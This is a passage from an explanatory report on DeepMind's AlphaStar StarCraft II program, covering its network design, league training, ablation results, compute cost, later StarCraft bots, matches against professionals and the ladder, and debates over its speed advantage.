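| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All six pairings |
| Maps in its human matches | One | Four |
| View | Whole map at once, apart from the fog of war | Through a movable camera |
| Training opponents | Agents with individual, changing aims | Three fixed types of agent |
| Days of training after imitation | 14 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
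| What played the matches | Several agents, drawn from the best mixture found | One network for each race |

TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks. An agent here is one network that plays the game. Both versions of AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against other agents. DeepMind published the full method only for the later version.

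### From a list of units to an action

The game sent AlphaStar a list of units, with properties such as type and position, and a small overview map, rather than the picture that a human player sees. The fog of war hid enemy units as usual. For visible enemies outside the camera view, the list gave only the owner, type and position. Within the view, the list included some details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy could fire again.

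The network had a separate component for each difficulty. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, compared every unit with every other, so its output for a tank could depend on the soldiers nearby. "Scatter connections" placed the results for each unit at its position on the map, where the network could combine them with the terrain. An LSTM, a component with memory, carried information from one moment to the next. The network had 139 million adjustable numbers but needed only 55 million of them to play. It used the rest during training to estimate which side was winning.

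AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far too many to score one by one. It therefore put each action together from parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. To build a barracks, for example, it would choose "build barracks", then a worker, a location and a waiting time. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

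P(action) = P(what) × P(when | what) × P(who | what, when) × P(where | what, when, who)

The bar means "given", so each choice can depend on the ones before it. The order shown here comes from an improved version that DeepMind released later. If each of the four parts had 100 options, the network would have to score only 400 options to choose among 100 million actions. For "who", a component called a pointer network picked units from the list one at a time, so it could handle an army of any size.

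AlphaStar set the delay before its next observation of the game. This delay averaged 370 milliseconds but was sometimes several seconds, and AlphaStar couldn't respond to anything that happened during it.

### Learning from human games

DeepMind used 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500. MMR is the ladder's measure of skill, and this cutoff left the top 22 percent of players. For each moment in a recording, the network gave a probability to every option for each part of the action. Training then reduced this total:

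loss = −Σ log P(the action the player took)

The player's action adds 2.3 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 10 percent, but only 0.7 if the network gave it 50 percent.

The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, which DeepMind called z. It listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, and everything the player had made by the end of the game. Given different summaries, the same network could play quite different strategies. DeepMind left z blank a tenth of the time, so the network also learned to play without it.

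The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate from 87 to 96 percent in Protoss-versus-Protoss games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84 percent of players on the human ladder. A year earlier, Tencent's TStarBots had lost most of their games against good amateurs.

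### Learning from wins and losses

In the second stage, AlphaStar received the usual reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. A second network estimated this reward in advance from the current situation. If the estimate, V, was 0.5, for example, AlphaStar was probably winning. Training made an action more likely if things then went better than V had predicted, and less likely if they went worse:

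change in each parameter ∝ ρ × (G − V) × (effect of that parameter on log P(action))

G is a measure of how things actually went after the action. The factor ρ corrects for old data, because the network had usually changed by the time it learned from a game:

ρ = the smaller of 1 and P(action now) / P(action when played)

If the current network would choose an action a tenth as often as the network that played the game, the action counts for a tenth as much. This correction comes from an existing method called V-trace. AlphaStar improved V with another standard method, TD(λ), which compares each estimate with later estimates and the final result.

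DeepMind added a new rule for G, called the upgoing policy update (UPGO):

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1) if the next action turned out at least as well as expected

G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) otherwise

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, which is zero until the game ends. Suppose AlphaStar attacks when V is 0. The attack goes well, and V rises to 0.3 and then to 0.5. AlphaStar then makes a mistake, which lowers V to −0.2, and loses the game. The final result would give the attack a score of −1, but UPGO uses the value of V just before the mistake, which gives it +0.5. AlphaStar can therefore learn from a good attack even if it later loses the game.

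Rewards for winning were not enough, because a good strategy often does badly until the agent learns to carry it out. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to build them and use them well in the same game by trial and error alone. DeepMind therefore used human data in two further ways. It penalized the agent more the further its action probabilities moved from those of the imitation network, and it gave the main agents extra rewards for following a z taken from a human game.

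One of these extra rewards depended on the "edit distance" between AlphaStar's build order and the human one, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human order was supply depot, barracks, refinery and AlphaStar built supply depot, barracks, barracks, the distance was one. Each extra reward applied only a quarter of the time. In its ladder games, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own strategy.

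### Why AlphaStar needed a league

Suppose StarCraft had only three strategies, where early attack beats growth, growth beats careful defence, and careful defence beats early attack. An agent that always attacks early starts playing against copies of itself and learns to defend. Its copies now defend too, so it switches to growth, and then back to attacking early. Each version beats the one before, but after three changes the agent is where it started. It may also have forgotten how to play the strategies it dropped. In its October blog post, DeepMind described this as an agent "chasing its tail".

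One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to practise against all past versions equally. In the example, the agent would end up choosing each strategy a third of the time, and no opponent could do better than break even against it. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own. But many past versions of a StarCraft agent are weak, and it learns little from beating them again. AlphaStar therefore met difficult opponents more often:

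chance of meeting opponent B ∝ (1 − P(beating B))^p

A higher p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The table uses p = 2 and invented win rates.

| Past opponent | Agent's win rate | Share of games if all are equal | Share with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks early | 90% | 33% | 1% |
| Defends | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Grows | 20% | 33% | 71% |

Playing against its past versions still prepares an agent only for strategies that it has tried. Suppose all of them handle the three strategies well but would lose to a "cannon rush", in which the opponent secretly builds armed towers next to the agent's base. If no version tries this, ordinary self-play won't reveal the weakness. DeepMind addressed this with league training, which adds agents trained to find such weaknesses.

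The main agents were the ones DeepMind intended to use, and it never reset them during training. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents, including themselves, and 50 percent against all past players in the league under the rule above. The other 15 percent were against past opponents they struggled against, including old versions they could no longer beat.

Main exploiters trained only against the main agents. An exploiter could learn the cannon rush even if that strategy would fail against all other opponents. Once the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the imitation network. The main agents would then face the cannon rush often, until they learned to stop it.

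League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They trained against all past players, and their frozen copies joined the league under a similar 70 percent rule. Each time a copy joined, the exploiter had a one-in-four chance of restarting. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. These 12 agents produced almost 900 frozen players over 44 days.

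DeepMind's first league instead gave agents different aims, which changed during training. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another had to beat many competitors and build more of a certain unit. Agents often attacked very early at first, but later abandoned this for strategies such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy.

The later league contained many circles of three players, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70 percent of the time. Across the whole league, DeepMind found about 3 million circles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat the older ones.

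The main exploiters did worse over time, which DeepMind took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a Tencent paper about a smaller copy of AlphaStar, argues from the same results that the main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents, so the computing power spent on them would have been better used elsewhere. Both may be right. An exploiter can keep losing because few weaknesses are left or because it has too little time to find them.

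### What each part contributed

DeepMind tested the parts by ablation, which means leaving some out and measuring the effect. These tests used Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map. The table gives Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength from chess, set so that a program that never acts scores zero. From the fifth row on, each row adds one part to the version in the row above.

| Player | Elo |
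|---|---|
| Built-in opponent, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, strongest that doesn't cheat | 603 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

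Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the "very easy" built-in opponent. Human data also helped well beyond the start of training. Reinforcement learning improved the imitation network by only 84 points, and adding a penalty for straying from human play gained another 380.

However, these tests lasted only 10 billion steps, which is a little over two days of training for one agent at the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. An agent without human data might have improved a great deal in 44 days. The results show that human data helped enormously in the shorter time, but they don't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without it.

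The exploiters together added 284 points. They had a larger effect on how hard the whole league was to exploit. That measure rose from 6 percent with main agents only to 35 percent with main exploiters added and 62 percent with both types of exploiter. Some of this improvement may have come from extra computing power, since every exploiter needs training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three types of agent significantly increases the computation.

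A similar difference appeared when DeepMind varied the main agents' opponents and left out the exploiters. An agent that played only its current self reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by an agent that also played past versions. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the agent with mixed opponents. Playing all past versions equally prevented most of the forgetting, with a worst-case win rate of 69 percent, but that agent's rating was only 1,143. An average rating can therefore hide a serious weakness against strategies the agent has forgotten how to beat.

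To compare network designs, DeepMind measured how often agents trained only by imitation beat the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Each row again adds one component.

| Network design | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 0% |
| With a choice of when to act next | 7% |
| With the pointer network for selecting units | 36% |
| With the transformer | 71% |
| With scatter connections | 87% |

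How much a component seems to contribute depends on when the researchers added it. The transformer, for instance, might have helped less if they hadn't already added the pointer network. Still, agents trained on the same human recordings ranged from never winning to usually winning, depending on their design.

The learning rules mattered too. Against a fixed set of opponents, the win rate was 49 percent with V-trace alone, 73 percent with TD(λ) added, and 82 percent with UPGO added as well. The largest effect in this group came from giving the network that estimated V information from the opponent's side during training, including what the fog of war hid from AlphaStar. Without this information, which AlphaStar could never use in a match, the win rate fell from 82 to 22 percent. It is easy to provide in a game, where the computer stores the full state, but many real problems have no such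 record of the hidden facts.

A later DeepMind study raised doubts about the memory component. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained an improved network by imitation only. With an LSTM for memory, it won 70 percent of games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, compared with 84 percent without memory. With a transformer as memory it won 89 percent, but only after twice as much training. This is surprising, since researchers had chosen StarCraft partly because it requires memory. But built-in opponents follow a narrow range of strategies, so remembering what a scout saw probably matters less against them than against people.

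DeepMind acknowledged that some parts of AlphaStar were more general than others. It described the network components and learning rules as widely applicable, but imitation needs a large supply of human examples, and people needed knowledge of StarCraft to choose what went into z. Since the penalty and z both depended on human games, much of AlphaStar's measured improvement came from the parts that are hardest to use where no such games exist.

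### What the effort cost

Training the league took 384 TPUs and about 50,000 ordinary processor cores. The 12 agents together played as many as 192,000 games at once. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that renting the TPUs for the final run would cost an outside researcher about $3.2 million. The estimate excludes the ordinary processors, earlier experiments and evaluation. The *Nature* paper has 42 authors, including the professional player Dario Wünsch.

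OpenAI's Dota 2 project ran at about the same time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company trained OpenAI Five between June 2018 and April 2019.

| | AlphaStar, October 2019 | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Human games imitated | 971,000 | None |
| Training opponents | A league | Its current self (80%) and past versions (20%) |
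| Length of training | 44 days | 180 days, spread over ten months |
| Main hardware | 384 TPUs | Up to 1,536 GPUs just for updating the network |
| Ordinary processor cores | 50,400 | 172,800 |
| Adjustable numbers in the network | 139 million | 159 million |
| Authors of the paper | 42 | 25 |

The projects used different chips, so the chip counts don't show which one used more computing power. Berner and colleagues wrote that contemporary projects, including AlphaStar, had "matched or slightly exceeded our scale".

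OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 without a league or human recordings, but it had more help of other kinds. Its designers rewarded it for things such as collecting resources, wrote scripts to buy its items, and had it play a restricted version of the game. Its success therefore doesn't show that AlphaStar's league and recordings were unnecessary.

OpenAI Five also shows that a final training run can use much less computation than it took to work out the design. The game and the program kept changing, so the team developed a method called "surgery" for transferring a trained network into a modified one without losing its skill, and used it more than 20 times. The whole run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The team then trained a new agent from scratch with the finished design. This took only 150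 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, and the new agent won over 98 percent of its games against the original.

### Later StarCraft II programs

AlphaStar's methods did not work unchanged at a smaller scale. Han and colleagues first built a small league like DeepMind's, in which agents generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. The researchers suspected that the agents weren't exploring enough.

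They solved this largely by adding more human knowledge. Some exploiters started from networks trained on human games with a particular strategy, such as attacking with workers at the start. Hand-written rules encouraged the main agent to make obvious responses, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, they also penalized the main agent for moving away from its own recent play. This penalty helped more than the rules did. Staying close to their imitation network had been holding the agent back, because that network was much weaker than DeepMind's.

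TStarBot-X trained for 57 days on 144 GPUs. It played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. It won 35 of 36 games against two players from Grandmaster, the top league, and two from Master, the league below. Neither Master player specialized in Zerg, so the 11 wins in 12 games against the Grandmasters are better evidence of its skill.

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported a stronger result without hand-written rules. The program, from the Beijing company inspir.ai, played Terran. Each of its agents played about 1,000 games at a time, compared with 16,000 for each of AlphaStar's, and accumulated 30 years of play. In June 2020, the program beat the Chinese professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. Like the earlier version of AlphaStar, it didn't have to move a camera.

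The team found much more efficient ways to train exploiters. One important early attack uses Reapers, which are fast Terran soldiers. Exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely learned to use this attack well, so the researchers started an exploiter from the current main agent and rewarded it for following that strategy. This exploiter became a much stronger opponent, and the main agent learned to defend against the attack, including when people used the strategy.

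In SCC's imitation stage, training on 4,638 recorded games worked about as well as training on 105,034, until the researchers increased the number of examples the network processed in each update. Mathieu and colleagues similarly found that a tenth of their recordings gave nearly the same result as all of them. They found that keeping only the best players' games made the network worse, because so few games remained. The network did best when it trained on everyone's games first and then on the best players' games.

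Wang and colleagues also tested how far SCC's skill carried over within StarCraft. Its reinforcement learning used only Terran against Terran games on one map. Before that stage, the program won between 8 and 38 percent of games against the strongest cheating built-in opponent, depending on the map and the opponent's race. Afterwards it won at least 96 percent in every combination, including on a map it had never trained on. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes AlphaStar as having "limited generalization". SCC's result suggests that this kind of training can produce skill that works beyond one map and one pairing, though a scripted opponent is a fairly easy test and SCC was not tested on other games.

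Other teams released open-source programs. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) presents a small version of AlphaStar built from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, announced that its program DI-star had reached the level of top professionals after five weeks of training. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* instead continued the older approach of shrinking the problem, by treating sequences of actions from expert games as single actions.

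Mathieu and colleagues trained agents on about 1.4 million recorded human games, without any practice games. The agents had to play all three races on ten maps. The best ones won at least 90 percent of games against a comparable version of AlphaStar's imitation network, but they were still far weaker than the finished AlphaStar, with Elo ratings of up to 1,578 compared with its 2,968. Several standard methods for learning from recordings couldn't beat plain imitation. By playing games, AlphaStar evidently learned a great deal that these methods couldn't extract from human recordings.

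Huang and colleagues made the most recent improvement to the league itself in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They gave each exploiter a specific goal, which made it better at finding weaknesses, and trained agents to model what the opponent was doing. They reported producing a better program than AlphaStar with orders of magnitude less computing power.

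A simpler real-time strategy game may not require a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain self-play, with no human data and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io also hides information and requires long-term planning, so neither feature by itself makes a league or human recordings essential. Nobody has reported a comparable result for the full game of StarCraft II.

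## AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar's first professional opponents were Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, and his teammate Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. It beat each of them 5–0 in matches that DeepMind held privately in December 2018. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. Later that year, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder and then against visitors at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention.

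### The matches against TLO and MaNa

All ten private games were Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst. TLO normally played Zerg, but DeepMind rated his Protoss play at Grandmaster level too. MaNa, a Protoss specialist, was a harder test. DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players and trained its agents for another week before he played them. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) says MaNa apparently came 13th in that year's world championship circuit.

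People who lose a game usually learn something about the opponent's habits and use it in the next one, but TLO and MaNa each played five games, every one against a different agent. Five games is also a short series. A program with a 55 percent chance of winning each game would win all five about one time in 20.

These agents could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden by the fog of war. For a live game on 24 January, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa, but DeepMind's internal ratings put it well above both professionals.

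MaNa won. He harassed the agent's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport. A single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft, could have shot it down, but the agent didn't build one and chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units. Meanwhile, MaNa built an army of Immortals, heavily armoured walkers, which defeated the agent's lighter Stalkers.

The camera, the shorter training or a weakness shared with the earlier agents could each explain the loss, and one game isn't enough to tell which did. The new agent's internal rating came from games against other agents, so it was a poor predictor of how the agent would handle a tactic those opponents might never have used.

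### The anonymous ladder games

In July 2019, players on the European server learned they could opt in to games against AlphaStar, and most did. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were. It played on four of the ladder's seven maps, the only ones left from its training after Blizzard changed the set. Human players also had to accept at least four of the seven.

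DeepMind tested AlphaStar after imitation alone, after 27 days in the league and at the end of training. The 27-day version was in the top 0.5 percent of players. The final version played 30 games with each race. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives these results:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Share of ranked players below it | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
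|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The ladder matches players with others of similar rating, so winning 18 games out of 30 is a good result at this level. DeepMind calculated the ratings from Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning:

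P(win) ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A player has a 50 percent chance of beating an equally rated opponent and an 84 percent chance of beating one rated 568 points lower. DeepMind estimated AlphaStar's rating by finding the value that made its actual wins and losses most likely. To check the method, DeepMind applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, almost exactly his official average of 6,336.

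TLO's rating was therefore a little higher than AlphaStar's best. According to the formula, AlphaStar would beat a player with his rating in about 46 percent of games as Protoss, 31 percent as Terran and 19 percent as Zerg. These figures are rough because, with only 30 games, luck alone could easily move each of AlphaStar's ratings by 130 points or more.

About 90,000 people were active enough to have a rank on the European server. Roughly 60 of them ranked above AlphaStar's Protoss, 130 above its Terran and 220 above its Zerg, going by the percentages in the table. The ranking covered only Europe, and every winner of the StarCraft II world championship before 2018 had been Korean.

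AlphaStar didn't stay anonymous for long. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. The accounts also never used control groups, which nearly all high-level players rely on to select a set of units quickly with an assigned key.

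By then the 27-day version had played 50 games with each race, and DeepMind stopped that test early, while the ratings were still rising. DeepMind switched the final version between several accounts during its games. Opponents who recognized AlphaStar could have changed how they played, so anonymity helped make the games a fair sample of ordinary ladder play. It also kept people from preparing for AlphaStar or playing it repeatedly on purpose.

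### The games at BlizzCon

At BlizzCon in Anaheim, California, on 1 and 2 November 2019, Blizzard set up computers where attendees could play AlphaStar, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. Joona Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player who competes as Serral, was among those who played. He had won the world championship in 2018, so he was a stronger opponent than TLO or MaNa.

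Evidence about AlphaStar's games against Serral is thin. In a forum thread (youngjiddle, 2019), the user sneakyfox reported that AlphaStar won 4–1 with both sides playing Zerg. Another user replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keys he normally presses to give orders. A third pointed out that at least one side was playing Protoss.

Even if the score is right, a player would beat an equally good opponent 4–1 or better about 19 percent of the time. Professionals also rely on years of practice with one keyboard layout, so the unfamiliar settings could have hurt Serral's play considerably. The games suggest that AlphaStar could win games against a world champion, but they are weak evidence that it was the better player.

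### Whether AlphaStar won by speed

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in its private matches, while its opponents MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678 respectively. It also reported that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed.

But average APM is a poor measure of useful speed. TLO held down keys that repeat a command rapidly, and the game counted every repeat. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of *effective* actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

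In the second game against MaNa, his fastest five seconds, at 615 actions per minute (APM), came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which had little effect on the game. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at 495 APM, came in the battle that probably decided the game, when it was moving soldiers into position, targeting the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground with a special ability, all without a misplaced click.

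A rate of 500 actions per minute (APM) is about 42 actions in five seconds. In 15 replays of games between professionals, players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. The comparison isn't exact because people often give orders to their bases during a fight, and these are hard to separate from orders to the army.

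Precise control mattered most with Stalkers, which can "blink", or teleport a short distance. If a player blinks each wounded Stalker out of range just before it dies, the army keeps nearly all its firepower. A large group of Immortals would normally beat a similar group of Stalkers, but AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so well that they won. Blizzard balanced these units for human players, so critics complained that AlphaStar had found a strategy that works only for a player with superhuman control.

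DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than quick, precise clicking. Its evidence was that an agent with a camera view became almost as strong on the internal leaderboard as one that saw the whole map. But this comparison tested only the effect of the camera, since both agents could still click quickly and precisely. The camera did make the game somewhat harder. In a separate test of agents trained only by imitation, it lowered the win rate from 96 to 87 percent against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

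Some experienced players defended AlphaStar on different grounds. They argued that people can press keys at 600 actions per minute but can't decide quickly enough in battle which unit needs which order. If so, fast control is a kind of fast thinking, and it separates professionals from amateurs. This is a good argument for counting fast control as skill at StarCraft. But researchers had chosen the game largely to test planning and adaptation, and a player who wins nearly every even fight needs less of both.

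Canaan and colleagues mention another defence, by Haomiao Huang, who argues that DeepMind wanted methods for real-world problems, where a program benefits from making full use of its strengths. This is reasonable if the aim is useful software, but it doesn't help determine whether AlphaStar made better decisions than MaNa. The replays suggest that superior control was a large part of AlphaStar's success.

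### The restrictions DeepMind added

For the ladder games, DeepMind consulted professionals and Blizzard employees, then made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. One of these actions could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions, so the limit allowed up to 792 APM in principle. Moving the camera also used up one of the 22, although the game doesn't count it.

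AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, but its reactions were slower than that because it also set a delay before each new observation. If something happened halfway through an average delay of 370 milliseconds, AlphaStar would respond about 300 milliseconds later. During a longer delay, it could respond much later than a person would.

StarCraft II also measures effective actions per minute, which is meant to exclude redundant commands. The table compares the final AlphaStar with human players on the ladder. The "top 0.1%" column gives the rate that AlphaStar and the human players each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

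| Race | Player | Average | Top 0.1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | People | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | People | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | People | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

With every race, AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute (APM) than people did, but its peaks were much lower. The human peaks are misleading because a Zerg player can order dozens of new soldiers by holding down one key, so a peak of 4,166 APM doesn't represent 4,166 separate decisions. Speed in battle is a better comparison, and the restrictions seem to have made a real difference there. In ladder replays that players shared that summer, AlphaStar's peaks reached about 380 APM and came outside combat.

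DeepMind also trained agents under different limits on how fast they could act, and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. Halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it to 1,145. Doubling the limit lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because the agent spent its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. These were short training runs with only Protoss, but they suggest that the later AlphaStar didn't need all the speed it was allowed.

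The limits didn't remove AlphaStar's advantage in precision. It could select any combination of its units, anywhere on the map, without drawing a box around them. It also received data on enemy armour upgrades, which people have to work out, and on units hidden behind others on the screen. But it chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points, so within the camera's view it aimed less accurately than people do.

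TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places at once. He wasn't an independent judge, because he worked on the project and had helped set the restrictions. The players who had spotted AlphaStar's accounts thought some of its actions were close to impossible for a person. The restrictions probably removed most, but not all, of the unfair advantage.

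### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a match between a program and a person can be fair or unfair. The table applies them to AlphaStar.

| Dimension | What has to be equal | AlphaStar's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Information about the game, and its form | AlphaStar received exact data instead of a picture. It saw the whole map in 2018 and used a camera in 2019. |
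| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | AlphaStar had no mouse to control. The speed limit was much stricter in 2019. |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Each 2018 agent had up to 200 years of practice. |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have learned | AlphaStar had imitated human games. TLO and MaNa had no AlphaStar games to study. |
| Compute | Computing power | AlphaStar needed one graphics card in a match but a great many chips in training. Nobody has a good way to compare this with a brain. |
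| Psychological | Effects of nerves and tiredness | These affected only the people. |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge | People had far more. |

Rules for contests between people usually cover only what players can see and do. If one player has practised more, knows more openings or stays calmer, spectators call that skill. By the same standard, the ladder games would be a reasonably fair test of playing strength, and the December matches a much less fair one.

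AlphaStar had 200 years of practice, so it didn't learn StarCraft as efficiently as a person, though this doesn't make its moves any weaker. Its inability to feel nervous may have helped it during the games. After losing, MaNa said he had realized how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

AlphaStar's advantage in knowledge probably mattered most in December. It had learned from a huge number of human games, while its opponents had never encountered anything like it and had no chance to study its games beforehand. They also faced a new agent in every game. MaNa won in January after playing five of these agents, although the January agent was also new.

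Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. That condition is too strict for judging who plays StarCraft better, since nobody demands it of a chess program. Their list is more useful for identifying which advantages could explain a particular win.

### Weaknesses in AlphaStar's play

Some of AlphaStar's habits looked like mistakes but may not have been. PCGamesN noted that in the games against TLO, AlphaStar repeatedly attacked up ramps, built far more workers than usual and didn't wall off its base early on. It also made many Disruptors, an unusual choice, but still won all five games. Diego Schwimer, a professional who plays as Kelazhur and advised DeepMind, said AlphaStar's style made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored.

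Other habits were plainly harmful. In the ladder games, AlphaStar sometimes trapped its own units inside its base with its buildings. It crowded its army into a narrow passage to reach one well-placed enemy. Players who studied the replays said that it scouted little and had trouble dealing with large air forces. When its strategy was failing, it tended to stick with it instead of switching to a different kind of army, which hurt it most in long games.

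One user in the thread with youngjiddle wrote that AlphaStar would walk into the same trap "again... and again", and cited the longest Terran-against-Zerg game that DeepMind released, in which the user thought AlphaStar looked foolish. People tend to share and discuss the strangest games, so these reports don't show how common such mistakes were. AlphaStar's rating already includes the games it lost because of these mistakes.

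AlphaStar's ladder rating doesn't show how it would do against someone who knew its weaknesses. Its network stayed fixed during the ladder test, so it couldn't learn from a loss, but a person could study the replay and try the same strategy again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the ladder games didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform under repeated play.

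DeepMind tested AlphaStar against 17 strategies that researchers had chosen by hand, such as the cannon rush. It trained separate agents to play these strategies and kept those agents out of the league in which AlphaStar learned. AlphaStar steadily improved against them as its training continued. This is evidence that the league prepared it for more than its usual opponents, but a person looking for a weakness isn't limited to 17 strategies and can change plans after every game.

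Dave Churchill, who runs the AIIDE contest, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The game MaNa won in January supports this, and OpenAI Five had shown a similar weakness once the public could play it freely. AlphaStar never had a comparable public test with full records, so nobody knows how far its results would have fallen in one.

### Beating a professional and beating everyone

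In the December matches, AlphaStar beat a top professional while playing one race on one map. It also had a better view of the game and fewer limits on its speed than it had later. The ladder games are better evidence of its general strength at StarCraft II. In those games it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and was close to some professionals when it played Protoss, but it was still weaker than the best players.

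Jon Dodge of Oregon State University, quoted in Scientific American, called this result "essentially" superhuman, which is true only in comparison with most players. The same article says that AlphaStar hadn't beaten the world's best player, whereas programs had done so in chess and Go, and Churchill said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". MaNa could still see weaknesses in its play. The games against Serral a few days later might have changed Churchill's mind, but there were too few of them, and too little is known about their conditions, to overturn the ladder results.

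Beating one top player doesn't show that a program would beat the others, because StarCraft strategies counter one another somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that overwhelms MaNa with Stalkers might lose to a player whose usual style counters Stalkers. Even the world's best player sometimes loses a series to a lower-ranked player.

DeepMind declared the StarCraft II challenge complete in October 2019 without having held the matches needed to show that AlphaStar was better than every human. That would have required long matches against several of the world's best players, in all the race pairings and under agreed limits on speed, with time for the players to study AlphaStar's games.

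## What experts forecast

In May and June 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, including beating the best StarCraft II players. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol about two months earlier, but StarCraft bots were still far weaker than professionals, and DeepMind had not yet announced its work on the game.

### The 2016 survey

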